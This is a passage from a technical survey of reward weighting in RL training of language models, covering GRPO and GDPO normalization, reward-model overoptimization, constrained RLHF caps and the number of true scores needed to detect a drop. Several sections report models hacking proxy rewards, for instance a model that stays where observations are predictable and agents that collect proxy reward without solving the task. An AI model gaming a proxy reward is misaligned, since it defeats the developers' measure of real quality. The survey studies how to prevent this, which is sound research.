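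Suppose a group contains one response of each kind. (The standard deviations in these examples divide by G − 1.)

| Response | Correctness | Format | Advantage, rewards summed first | Advantage, rewards normalized separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, good format | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Correct, bad format | 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Wrong, good format | −3 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Wrong, bad format | −3 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

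When GRPO sums the rewards before normalizing them, being correct adds 1.71 to the advantage and good format adds 0.28, although both have an assigned weight of 1. Normalizing each reward separately makes the two contributions equal.

### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, January 2026) proposed normalizing each reward separately within the group, multiplying the results by the written weights and adding them. The method then normalizes the sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

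The argument for GDPO starts with groups of two responses, each scored on two binary rewards. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, because the better response earned one reward. In another they are 0 and 2, because it earned both. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first and ±1.41 in the second, so the model learns more from the response that earned both rewards.

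Another example from Liu, Dong and colleagues doesn't work. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. The advantages for each reward are non-zero, but they are exact opposites, so at equal weights they add up to zero.

Separate normalization can also give a correct response with bad format the same advantage as a wrong response with good format, as in the table above. In that example, GRPO gives the correct response a clearly higher advantage.

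### Results on tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained two small models on about 4,000 tool-calling examples, five times with each method. The table shows average results, in percent, on a function-calling benchmark.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
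| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

The zero probably comes from groups in which correctness doesn't vary. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the format reward to full strength in those groups. Without the division, the format reward stays small next to the correctness reward from other groups, and the model never learns the format.

In the mathematics experiments, a response received one reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for using at most 4,000 tokens. GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons (three models on five benchmarks). Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four.

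| Model | AIME: untrained | AIME: GRPO | AIME: GDPO | Five-benchmark average: untrained | Average: GRPO | Average: GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 70.9 |

The average gain over GRPO is large only for the smallest model, whose GRPO run began to deteriorate after about 400 of its 500 steps. On AIME, the hardest benchmark, every trained model was less accurate than before training, because the length reward had made responses much shorter and less often correct.

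On four sets of programming problems, GDPO raised the share of tests passed from an average of 60.9% to 63.4%. When the researchers added a third reward for code that runs without errors, programs from the two methods passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO's had fewer errors.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, by Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), reports a similar gain of about 2% over GRPO on questions about images.

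### When no response succeeds

Suppose the true reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and one response in a group of eight succeeds. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the success gets an advantage of 0.875/0.354 = 2.47 and each failure gets −0.35. If four succeed, each success gets only 0.94. Normalization therefore gives successes more weight when they are rare in their group.

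If no attempt in a group succeeds, the true reward contributes nothing to the update. A separately normalized proxy still has its full weight, even if its scores range only from 0.50 to 0.52, so the update from that group depends entirely on the proxy.

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, turn this into a measure of effective weight. They add up a reward's squared advantages over a batch. Under GDPO, every group in which the reward varies contributes exactly G − 1, and every other group contributes nothing. The total is therefore

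(number of groups) × (share of groups in which the reward varies) × (G − 1).

If a model solves each problem 5% of the time, the probability that a group of eight attempts contains a success is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%. A proxy that varies in every group then supplies about three quarters of the combined total, even though the two rewards are assigned equal weights. If the success rate is 1%, the proxy supplies 93%.

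### Larger weights compared with conditional rewards

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested whether a smaller written weight would limit the length reward's influence. With the weight on correctness fixed at 1, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share rose clearly only at 0.25. They conclude that a model tends to optimize the easier reward even when the harder one has a larger weight.

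The formula explains part of this for GRPO. If every response to a problem is wrong, only the length reward varies, and its weight cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a weight of 0.25 has the same effect as a weight of 1. Under GDPO the weight does not cancel within the group, but the model still learns only from the length reward in that group.

Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer removes it from such groups. Programming methods likewise count a reasoning score only if the code passes its tests. The table shows the effect on DeepSeek-R1-7B of making the length reward conditional.

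| Length reward | AIME accuracy, GRPO | AIME overlong, GRPO | AIME accuracy, GDPO | AIME overlong, GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For any short response | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Only for short, correct responses | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With the conditional reward, GDPO's model beat the untrained one on AIME, and its average over the five benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 70.3%. GRPO's average stayed at 68.3%. The conditional reward also made the effect of lowering the weight more predictable, with overlong responses becoming steadily more common as the weight fell.

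The condition helps most on hard problems. Ignoring normalization, suppose a short response is right 30% of the time and a long one 70%. With the ordinary length reward, the short response averages 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 and the long one 0.7. With the conditional reward, the short response averages 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than the long one's 0.7. Some bias toward short responses remains, as with gated step scores: a short response that is right 60% of the time averages 1.2, still more than the long one.

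*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition the other way round when training a model to describe images. The model earns a reward for fluent writing only if its description's length is within set bounds relative to a reference.

### Later results and rival weightings

Attempts to reproduce GDPO's advantage gave mixed results. Zheng and colleagues confirmed the gain on tool calling, using five runs per method and a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 48.5% to 50.4% and its format score from 81.0% to 97.1%. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) found a gain for the 1.5B model but a small drop for the 3B model, from 36.3% to 35.6%.

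In mathematics, Zheng and colleagues found that after 50 training steps, all three models were 0.8 to 1.4 points more accurate when trained with GRPO than with GDPO, though the GRPO-trained models produced more overlong responses. The original runs were ten times as long, and GDPO's accuracy recovered later in those runs.

*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result. After GDPO training, two Qwen3 base models averaged 13.4% and 14.7% on mathematics, down from 25.8% and 33.3% before training, while nearly all their responses met the length limit. In the same paper, separate normalization without the batch step reached 38.8% and 45.4%. Separate normalization alone therefore can't explain the failure, which might come from the batch step or from some other setting.

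Several successors keep the separate normalization but adjust the weights during training. They disagree about how to weight a reward the model has nearly mastered. He et al. object that GDPO inflates the leftover noise in such a reward. In their example, differences of ±0.05 become ±1.41, almost as large as the useful signal from the other reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) similarly derives that noise in the GRPO update grows as a prompt's rewards become more alike.

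Suppose 99% of responses meet the length limit and 50% are correct. In a group of eight where four responses are correct and one is too long, the methods multiply the normalized length reward by the following amounts, relative to correctness:

| Method | What sets the weight | Relative weight on length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPO | The designer (equal weights here) | 1 |
| DVAO | The reward's spread within the group | 0.66 |
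| SAW | Its spread across the batch, divided by its mean | 0.10 |
| SA-MRPO | Its distance from the maximum | 0.02 |
| DARA | How rarely it varies within a group | 3.6 |

SA-MRPO, introduced in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, with one training run per setting. DARA, from Zheng and colleagues, does the opposite and raises the weight on the length reward as overlong responses become rare. It reached 99% compliance in at most about half as many steps as GDPO. At step 50, its direct version was 1.5 and 2.1 points less accurate than GDPO on two of the three mathematics models. A version that amplifies only positive advantages lost less accuracy.

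DVAO's formula multiplies each normalized reward by its own standard deviation, which undoes the separate normalization. As a result, the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) again produce identical advantages, which is the problem GDPO was designed to fix. Yet DVAO was more accurate than GDPO on all three models in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics tests. Distinguishing between those totals may matter less than how much influence the length reward has.

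None of these formulas depends on which reward defines success. DARA strengthens whichever reward rarely varies, whether that is the true reward or a nearly mastered proxy. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) raises a related concern about training agents for caregivers, where GDPO would treat safety as just one of five rewards.

Other critics question whether adjusting the normalization is enough. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is still a form of reward weighting, so conflicting rewards still pull the same policy in different directions. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adds a correction for correlations between rewards, but acknowledges that applying it to GDPO may only rescale the whole update.

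### How normalization can undo a potential's cancellation

With potential-based shaping, the bonuses over an episode should cancel except for a starting term. That term is the same for every response to a prompt, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. But if the cancellation is imperfect and leaves totals of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 in a group of failed responses, GRPO normalizes them to −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, the same values it would produce from totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

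*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. A language model performed household tasks in text and predicted its next observation at each step. It earned a reward of 10 for completing the task, plus 0.1 times the change in its prediction score from one step to the next. These bonuses telescope, so they could add at most 0.1 to an episode's total reward.

However, the training code normalized individual steps rather than episode totals. This credited an action for raising the prediction score and penalized a later action when the score fell. In groups where every attempt failed, dividing by the standard deviation also cancelled the factor of 0.1, and advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9. The model learned to stay where everything was predictable, so its predictions became perfect but its success rate fell to zero.

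All eleven runs that kept using this reward collapsed, and reducing the factor from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to 51.6%, compared with 52.6% for the same method without the prediction reward. Normalizing the two rewards separately and capping the proxy's share prevented the collapse but gave lower success rates than training without the proxy.

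The prediction score also depends on the policy, so the original shaping theorem doesn't strictly apply. But the rescue shows that the normalization caused the collapse. Both here and in tool calling, the division amplifies a small reward when the larger one doesn't vary. That helps if the small reward is for a format the model needs, and hurts if the model can exploit the reward. This is why removing the division helped here and failed in tool calling.

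### Running averages, PopArt and separate value heads

This problem of scale predates language-model training. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that the size of an agent's value errors depends on the discount factor and on the scale and density of its rewards, and lists the fixes used at the time. One was reward clipping, which makes events worth 10 and 400 points both count as 1.

Another common fix divides each reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which can change the effective weights during training. Suppose the true reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. If an agent succeeds in 1% of episodes, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so each success counts as 10. Once the agent succeeds half the time, each success counts as 2. If the proxy's scale stays the same, the true reward loses four fifths of its relative weight as the agent improves.

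PopArt, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, normalizes the targets of the value network instead. Whenever its running mean and standard deviation change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same when converted back to the original scale. For example, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, an output of 1.5 stands for a value of 16. If the mean changes to 12 and the standard deviation to 8, PopArt changes the output to 0.5, which still stands for 16. Without this adjustment, the output would remain 1.5, which would now stand for 24.

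An agent's value network can also have a separate output, or head, for each reward. Burda and colleagues used two heads so that the novelty bonus could have its own discount factor. The written weights still apply if the agent converts the value estimates back to their original units before adding the advantages. If it adds normalized advantages instead, the weights change as they do under GDPO.

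### A true reward seen on 5% of episodes

Suppose an evaluator scores a random 5% of episodes and the training code uses zero for the missing scores. The true reward then contributes 0.05J on average, so its effective weight falls to 0.05. A designer who wrote r + 0.1h is in effect training on 0.05r + 0.1h, which has the same best policy as r + 2h. On the five-step road, a proxy weight of 0.1 was safe, but at a weight of 2 the best policy shuttles back and forth forever.

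Dividing each observed score by 0.05 restores the average, because each scored success now counts as 20. But it also makes the rewards much noisier: if half the episodes succeed, the variance rises from 0.25 to 0.5/0.05 − 0.25 = 9.75, so the agent needs about 39 times as many episodes to estimate J as precisely. The correction also requires knowing how likely each episode was to be scored. If the evaluator looks more often at suspicious episodes, the code has to divide each score by that episode's probability of being scored.

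A prediction r̂ of the true reward can reduce the noise. The code uses r̂ for every episode and adds (r − r̂)/0.05 when the evaluator supplies a score. The average is still J, even if the predictions are biased. If their mean squared error is 0.1, the variance falls from 9.75 to 0.25 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.15.

With separate group normalization, dividing by 0.05 has no effect because the constant cancels. Normalization also distorts the advantages if missing scores count as zero. If five of eight responses succeed but the evaluator scores only one of them, that response gets an advantage of 2.47, while the other four successes get −0.35, the same as the failures. The code should therefore compare scored responses only with one another. Scoring every response to 5% of the prompts gives 20 times as many pairs of scored responses to the same prompt as scoring 5% of responses at random, though it covers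 fewer prompts.

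## Dialogue models: capping the proxy with occasional true scores

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but judging a reply in a conversation usually takes a person, and people can't score every reply a model writes during training. Developers therefore collect human comparisons between replies and train a reward model to predict which reply people prefer. This reward model is the proxy and scores every reply. Developers measure the true reward, human judgement, only occasionally. Those measurements are too few to train on directly, but they may show when to stop raising the proxy score.

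### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training continues too long. Because human scores would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then trained language models with PPO, using the proxies' scores as the reward.

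As the proxy score climbed, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The usual name for this is overoptimization. The researchers tracked how far each model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which is the average over the model's own replies of

log [π(reply) / π₀(reply)],

where π₀ is the starting model. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score closely followed

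R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain has disappeared by d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far from the start.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. The size of the language model hardly mattered, with the gold score peaking at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The researchers attribute the fall in gold score after the peak mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer replies were always better in its training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

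In current models, the true score can still fall while the proxy score rises. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to judge each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded responses on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and was about 28% at step 600, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

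Dropping a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each step reduced the decline. On science questions, the stronger judge's score averaged up to 57.4% over steps 400 to 600, compared with 50.4% in the ordinary run. But the ordinary run had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have helped more.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found the same rise and fall in dialogue, whether models trained on single replies or whole simulated conversations. Among other habits, the models learned to ask several questions in one reply. Quality can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve, according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). If quality falls from the start, the best cap is zero steps of proxy training.

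### Finding the level where a reward stops helping

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used occasional evaluations to cap two proxies at once. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One proxy was METEOR, a formula that compares a reply's wording with the line a person wrote. The other was a learned classifier that gave 1 if the reply's intent, such as asking a question, matched that of the person's line, and 0 otherwise.

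The stand-in for true quality averaged three other measures of overlap with the person's line and three measures of the text's diversity and length. Moskovitz and colleagues chose it so that quality would rise and then fall under both proxies, and did not intend it to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether a cap can prevent overoptimization, but not how often overoptimization occurs.

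To find the caps, they trained five models on each proxy alone and evaluated each model 20 times during training. They then fitted a smooth surface that predicts quality from the two proxy scores. The surface peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which means matching the person's intent in about half the replies. Using only five evaluations per run, or 50 in total, gave a surface with much the same shape and a peak in the same region.

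The joint peak differed from the levels they found by studying each proxy separately. A small example shows why. Let x and y be two proxy scores, and suppose true quality is

x + y − x² − y² − xy.

When either x or y is 0, quality peaks with the other at 0.5. Raising both to 0.5 gives a quality of 0.25, no better than raising only one. The joint peak is at x = y = 1/3, where quality is 0.333. This could happen if both proxies reward length, so that raising one leaves less room to raise the other.

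### Holding the rewards at their levels

In the most successful method, ξ-PPO, the model's main objective is to stay close to its starting point, and the two proxies become constraints. Each proxy has its own Lagrange multiplier. Unlike the multiplier in EIPO and HEPO, it can go negative, which pushes a score that is above its level back down. The model trains on the advantage

(2 − w₁ − w₂) · A_close + w₁ · A_METEOR + w₂ · A_intent,

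where A_close is the advantage for staying close, and w₁ and w₂ are the multipliers squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. If METEOR is too low and intent too high, the weights might be 0.6 and −0.2. Training then rewards METEOR, penalizes matching the intent, and puts a weight of 1.6 on staying close.

The table compares the ways of using the levels.

| Method | Objective | Final quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
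| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the start, with each proxy at its level | Highest |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the start, with each proxy at or above its level | Slightly lower |
| All-PPO | Maximize both proxies, but keep each at or below its level | Lower than both |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize squared distance from the levels, with fixed weights | Lower than both |

ξ-PPO and μ-PPO also beat ordinary PPO on a fixed blend of the proxies. The comparison was fair in one respect, because the researchers chose the blend's weights from ten training runs, as many as they used to find the levels. All-PPO probably did badly because its objective pushes the proxies up while its constraints push them down, which made the multipliers swing back and forth.

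Lowering the levels by 10% sped up early progress but reduced final quality, and raising them by 10% let the model overoptimize. Levels found separately also did worse than those found jointly. When training ran three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable than the fixed blend, although one of its three runs became unstable and lost quality.

True scores set the caps on the proxy scores but never enter the training reward. Among replies with the same proxy scores, the model prefers those closest to what it would have written without this training. The score that stands in for true quality is also a weak guide to good conversation. In one test, the speaker had just been rejected by a university. The actual human reply expressed sympathy, while ξ-PPO replied "What did you do?", which scored 0.65, and ordinary PPO replied "What were you trying to hide", which scored 0.62.

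### Searching for the levels during one run

Finding the levels this way takes ten training runs before the real one. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search within a single run, using a method called Nelder–Mead. With two proxies, it keeps three candidate pairs of levels:

1. ξ-PPO trains the model until it reaches a pair, and an evaluation measures its quality there.
2. After testing all three pairs, the search replaces the worst with its mirror image on the other side of the midpoint between the other two.
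3. If the new pair does well, the search tries going further in that direction. If the pair does badly, the search tries a point closer in.

Suppose the two better pairs are (0.20, 0.46) and (0.22, 0.46), and the worst is (0.20, 0.42). The midpoint of the better two is (0.21, 0.46), so the next pair is (0.22, 0.50).

The search produced a strong model in 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for the other methods, including their preliminary runs. With three proxies, it beat a fixed blend while using a third as many steps. It sometimes settled on a pair that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and sometimes passed through a high-quality region during training without evaluating there. The range of achievable levels was small, so the starting pairs may already have been fairly good.

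*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a baseline, adapting it to a single learned reward model, and uses a gold model to find the level at which to cap the proxy reward.

### Stopping under a bound on the proxy's error

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive when to stop optimizing the proxy from an assumption about how wrong it can be. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected return is the dot product of this list and the rewards. They measure how much two reward functions disagree by the angle between their reward vectors, after removing differences that can't affect how each ranks policies.

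Suppose the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. An update that changes the occupancy can't lower the true return if the direction of the change is within 90° − θ of the proxy. This is the same as requiring the proxy return to rise by at least

sin θ · (length of the proxy vector)

per unit of distance moved. Training stops when the proxy rises more slowly than this. At θ = 30°, it stops once the gain per unit of distance is less than half of what moving straight along the proxy would give. The gain shrinks during training because the policy runs into limits, such as actions whose frequency has already reached zero.

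Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Without it, true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any reward within the angle would start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

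Expert judgements could supply an estimate of θ, but the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too small. Applying the rule to a language model would also require approximating the occupancy, because there are too many possible replies to list the frequency of each one.

### Limiting drift from a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues turn a very similar condition into a penalty. If r is the correlation between proxy and true rewards on a trusted policy's behaviour, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy there, they maximize

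(average proxy reward) − σ√(1 − r²) · D.

D measures how far the new policy's occupancy has moved from the trusted policy's. Its square, the χ² divergence, is the average of (new frequency / trusted frequency) − 1 over the new policy's behaviour. The correlation r is the cosine of an angle, so √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle, as in the stopping rule.

They prove that the true reward improves by at least

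(proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · D) / r,

with both gains in standard deviations. At r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 at D = 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.375. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.1 but D to 2, the bound is −0.125 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

Setting this cap requires true scores before training to estimate the correlation r. With 200 scored samples and r near 0.8, the standard error is roughly 0.025. But if the trusted policy does something exploitable once in 10,000 samples, those 200 will probably miss it, and the estimate of r may be too high.

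The table shows the true reward in the four realistic settings. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
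| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Penalizing changes in actions failed for glucose control because giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions but lets blood glucose drift far outside the healthy range. In chat with single replies, the model's reply doesn't affect the next prompt, so limiting changes in actions is equivalent to limiting changes in occupancy, but the two differ in longer conversations. The results use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, so choosing it required additional true scores.

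Sometimes no penalty weight ranks an improved policy above both the trusted policy and a reward-hacking one. Suppose the improved policy gains 1 in proxy reward at a distance of 2, while the hacking policy gains 4 at a distance of 3. The improved policy scores higher than the trusted one only if the weight is below 0.5, and higher than the hacking one only if the weight is above 3. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found many such cases in small grid environments.

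### Ceilings and automatic stopping

A simpler method caps the score of each reply. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), a lower cap reduced hacking and helped the model's replies win more comparisons. However, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that a hard cap treats excellent replies the same as acceptable ones, which sometimes gave worse results than no cap. Capping the total proxy reward doesn't rule out hacking. In both tasks in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), the proxy return was provably capped and solving the task was optimal, but the agents collected the proxy reward without solving the task.

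*EvalStop* (2026) instead stops a run when its scores on separate evaluations fall. In simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped were reward hacking, and it stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops a run when a statistical detector detects reward hacking. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, this beat a KL penalty with the same reward model.

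### How many true scores reveal a drop

Suppose a developer scores n replies from an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and n from the current one. To detect a drop of δ in the average score, the developer needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · 2σ²(1 − ρ) / δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual scores, and ρ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' scores on the same prompt, or 0 if the prompts differ. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real drop, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842. If each reply is rated either good or bad and about half are good, σ is 0.5. The table gives n for each checkpoint.

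| Drop | Different prompts | Same prompts, ρ = 0.5 | Same prompts, ρ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 310 | 155 | 62 |
| 5 points | 1,240 | 620 | 250 |
| 2 points | 7,700 | 3,900 | 1,550 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many true scores, so small checks detect overoptimization only after true performance has fallen considerably. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that accuracy on 84 legal reasoning questions fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. If we treat the scores as independent, the first drop is smaller than its standard error of 7.7 points, and only the total drop by step 45 is distinguishable from noise. Detecting a 6-point drop would take about 860 questions per checkpoint, or half that with ρ = 0.5.

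Real evaluations may need more scores than this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical reported standard errors are 40–60% too small. At that size, reaching the intended precision would take 2.8 to 6.3 times as many scores. The formula is also unreliable for small samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

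Repeated checks require even more true scores. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping the overall chance near 5% means allowing only 0.25% per check, which roughly doubles n. Detecting a 5-point drop with ρ = 0.5 then takes about 1,330 scores per check, or 27,000 for the run. Sequential tests can save labels by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and they remain valid however often the developer checks the results. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) designs such tests for model updates. It also cites a result that correcting an automatic judge's scores with human labels saves at most half the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

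### Stale caps and overfitted checks

Capping the proxy score relies on a given score reflecting the same quality throughout training. A model may reach a METEOR score of 0.23 early in training by answering sensibly, then later maintain it by copying words from the conversation. The multipliers depend only on the score, so they would not correct this.

A cap on KL divergence that suits one optimization method can be wrong for another. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tested choosing the reply with the highest proxy score from many samples, and quality peaked at a much smaller divergence than with reinforcement learning. The relationship between proxy and gold scores differed less between the two methods, so a cap on the proxy score should transfer better.

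Retraining the reward model on fresh human comparisons can delay the fall in gold score. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, dividing a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, but each round needs new labels. A new reward model may also use a different scale, in which case the old cap no longer applies.

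Developers can overfit to the checks. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each evaluation has a standard error of 2.5 points. The highest score will overstate that checkpoint's quality by about 4.7 points on average, so later checkpoints will seem worse. The Nelder–Mead search also picks the highest of several noisy measurements. Moskovitz and colleagues used the same quality measure to set the levels and to compare the methods, so part of the gain may be specific to that measure.

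An automatic judge's errors can also change as the model changes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cautions that a judge that agrees with human preferences on a fixed set of stories may still be unreliable on the model's later outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their "true" reward model could also be hacked, so they did not train a chat model on it. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a few human labels to determine whether a change in scores comes from the system or from its judge. Developers can also set aside some prompts until they have chosen the final model, then have people score its responses once.
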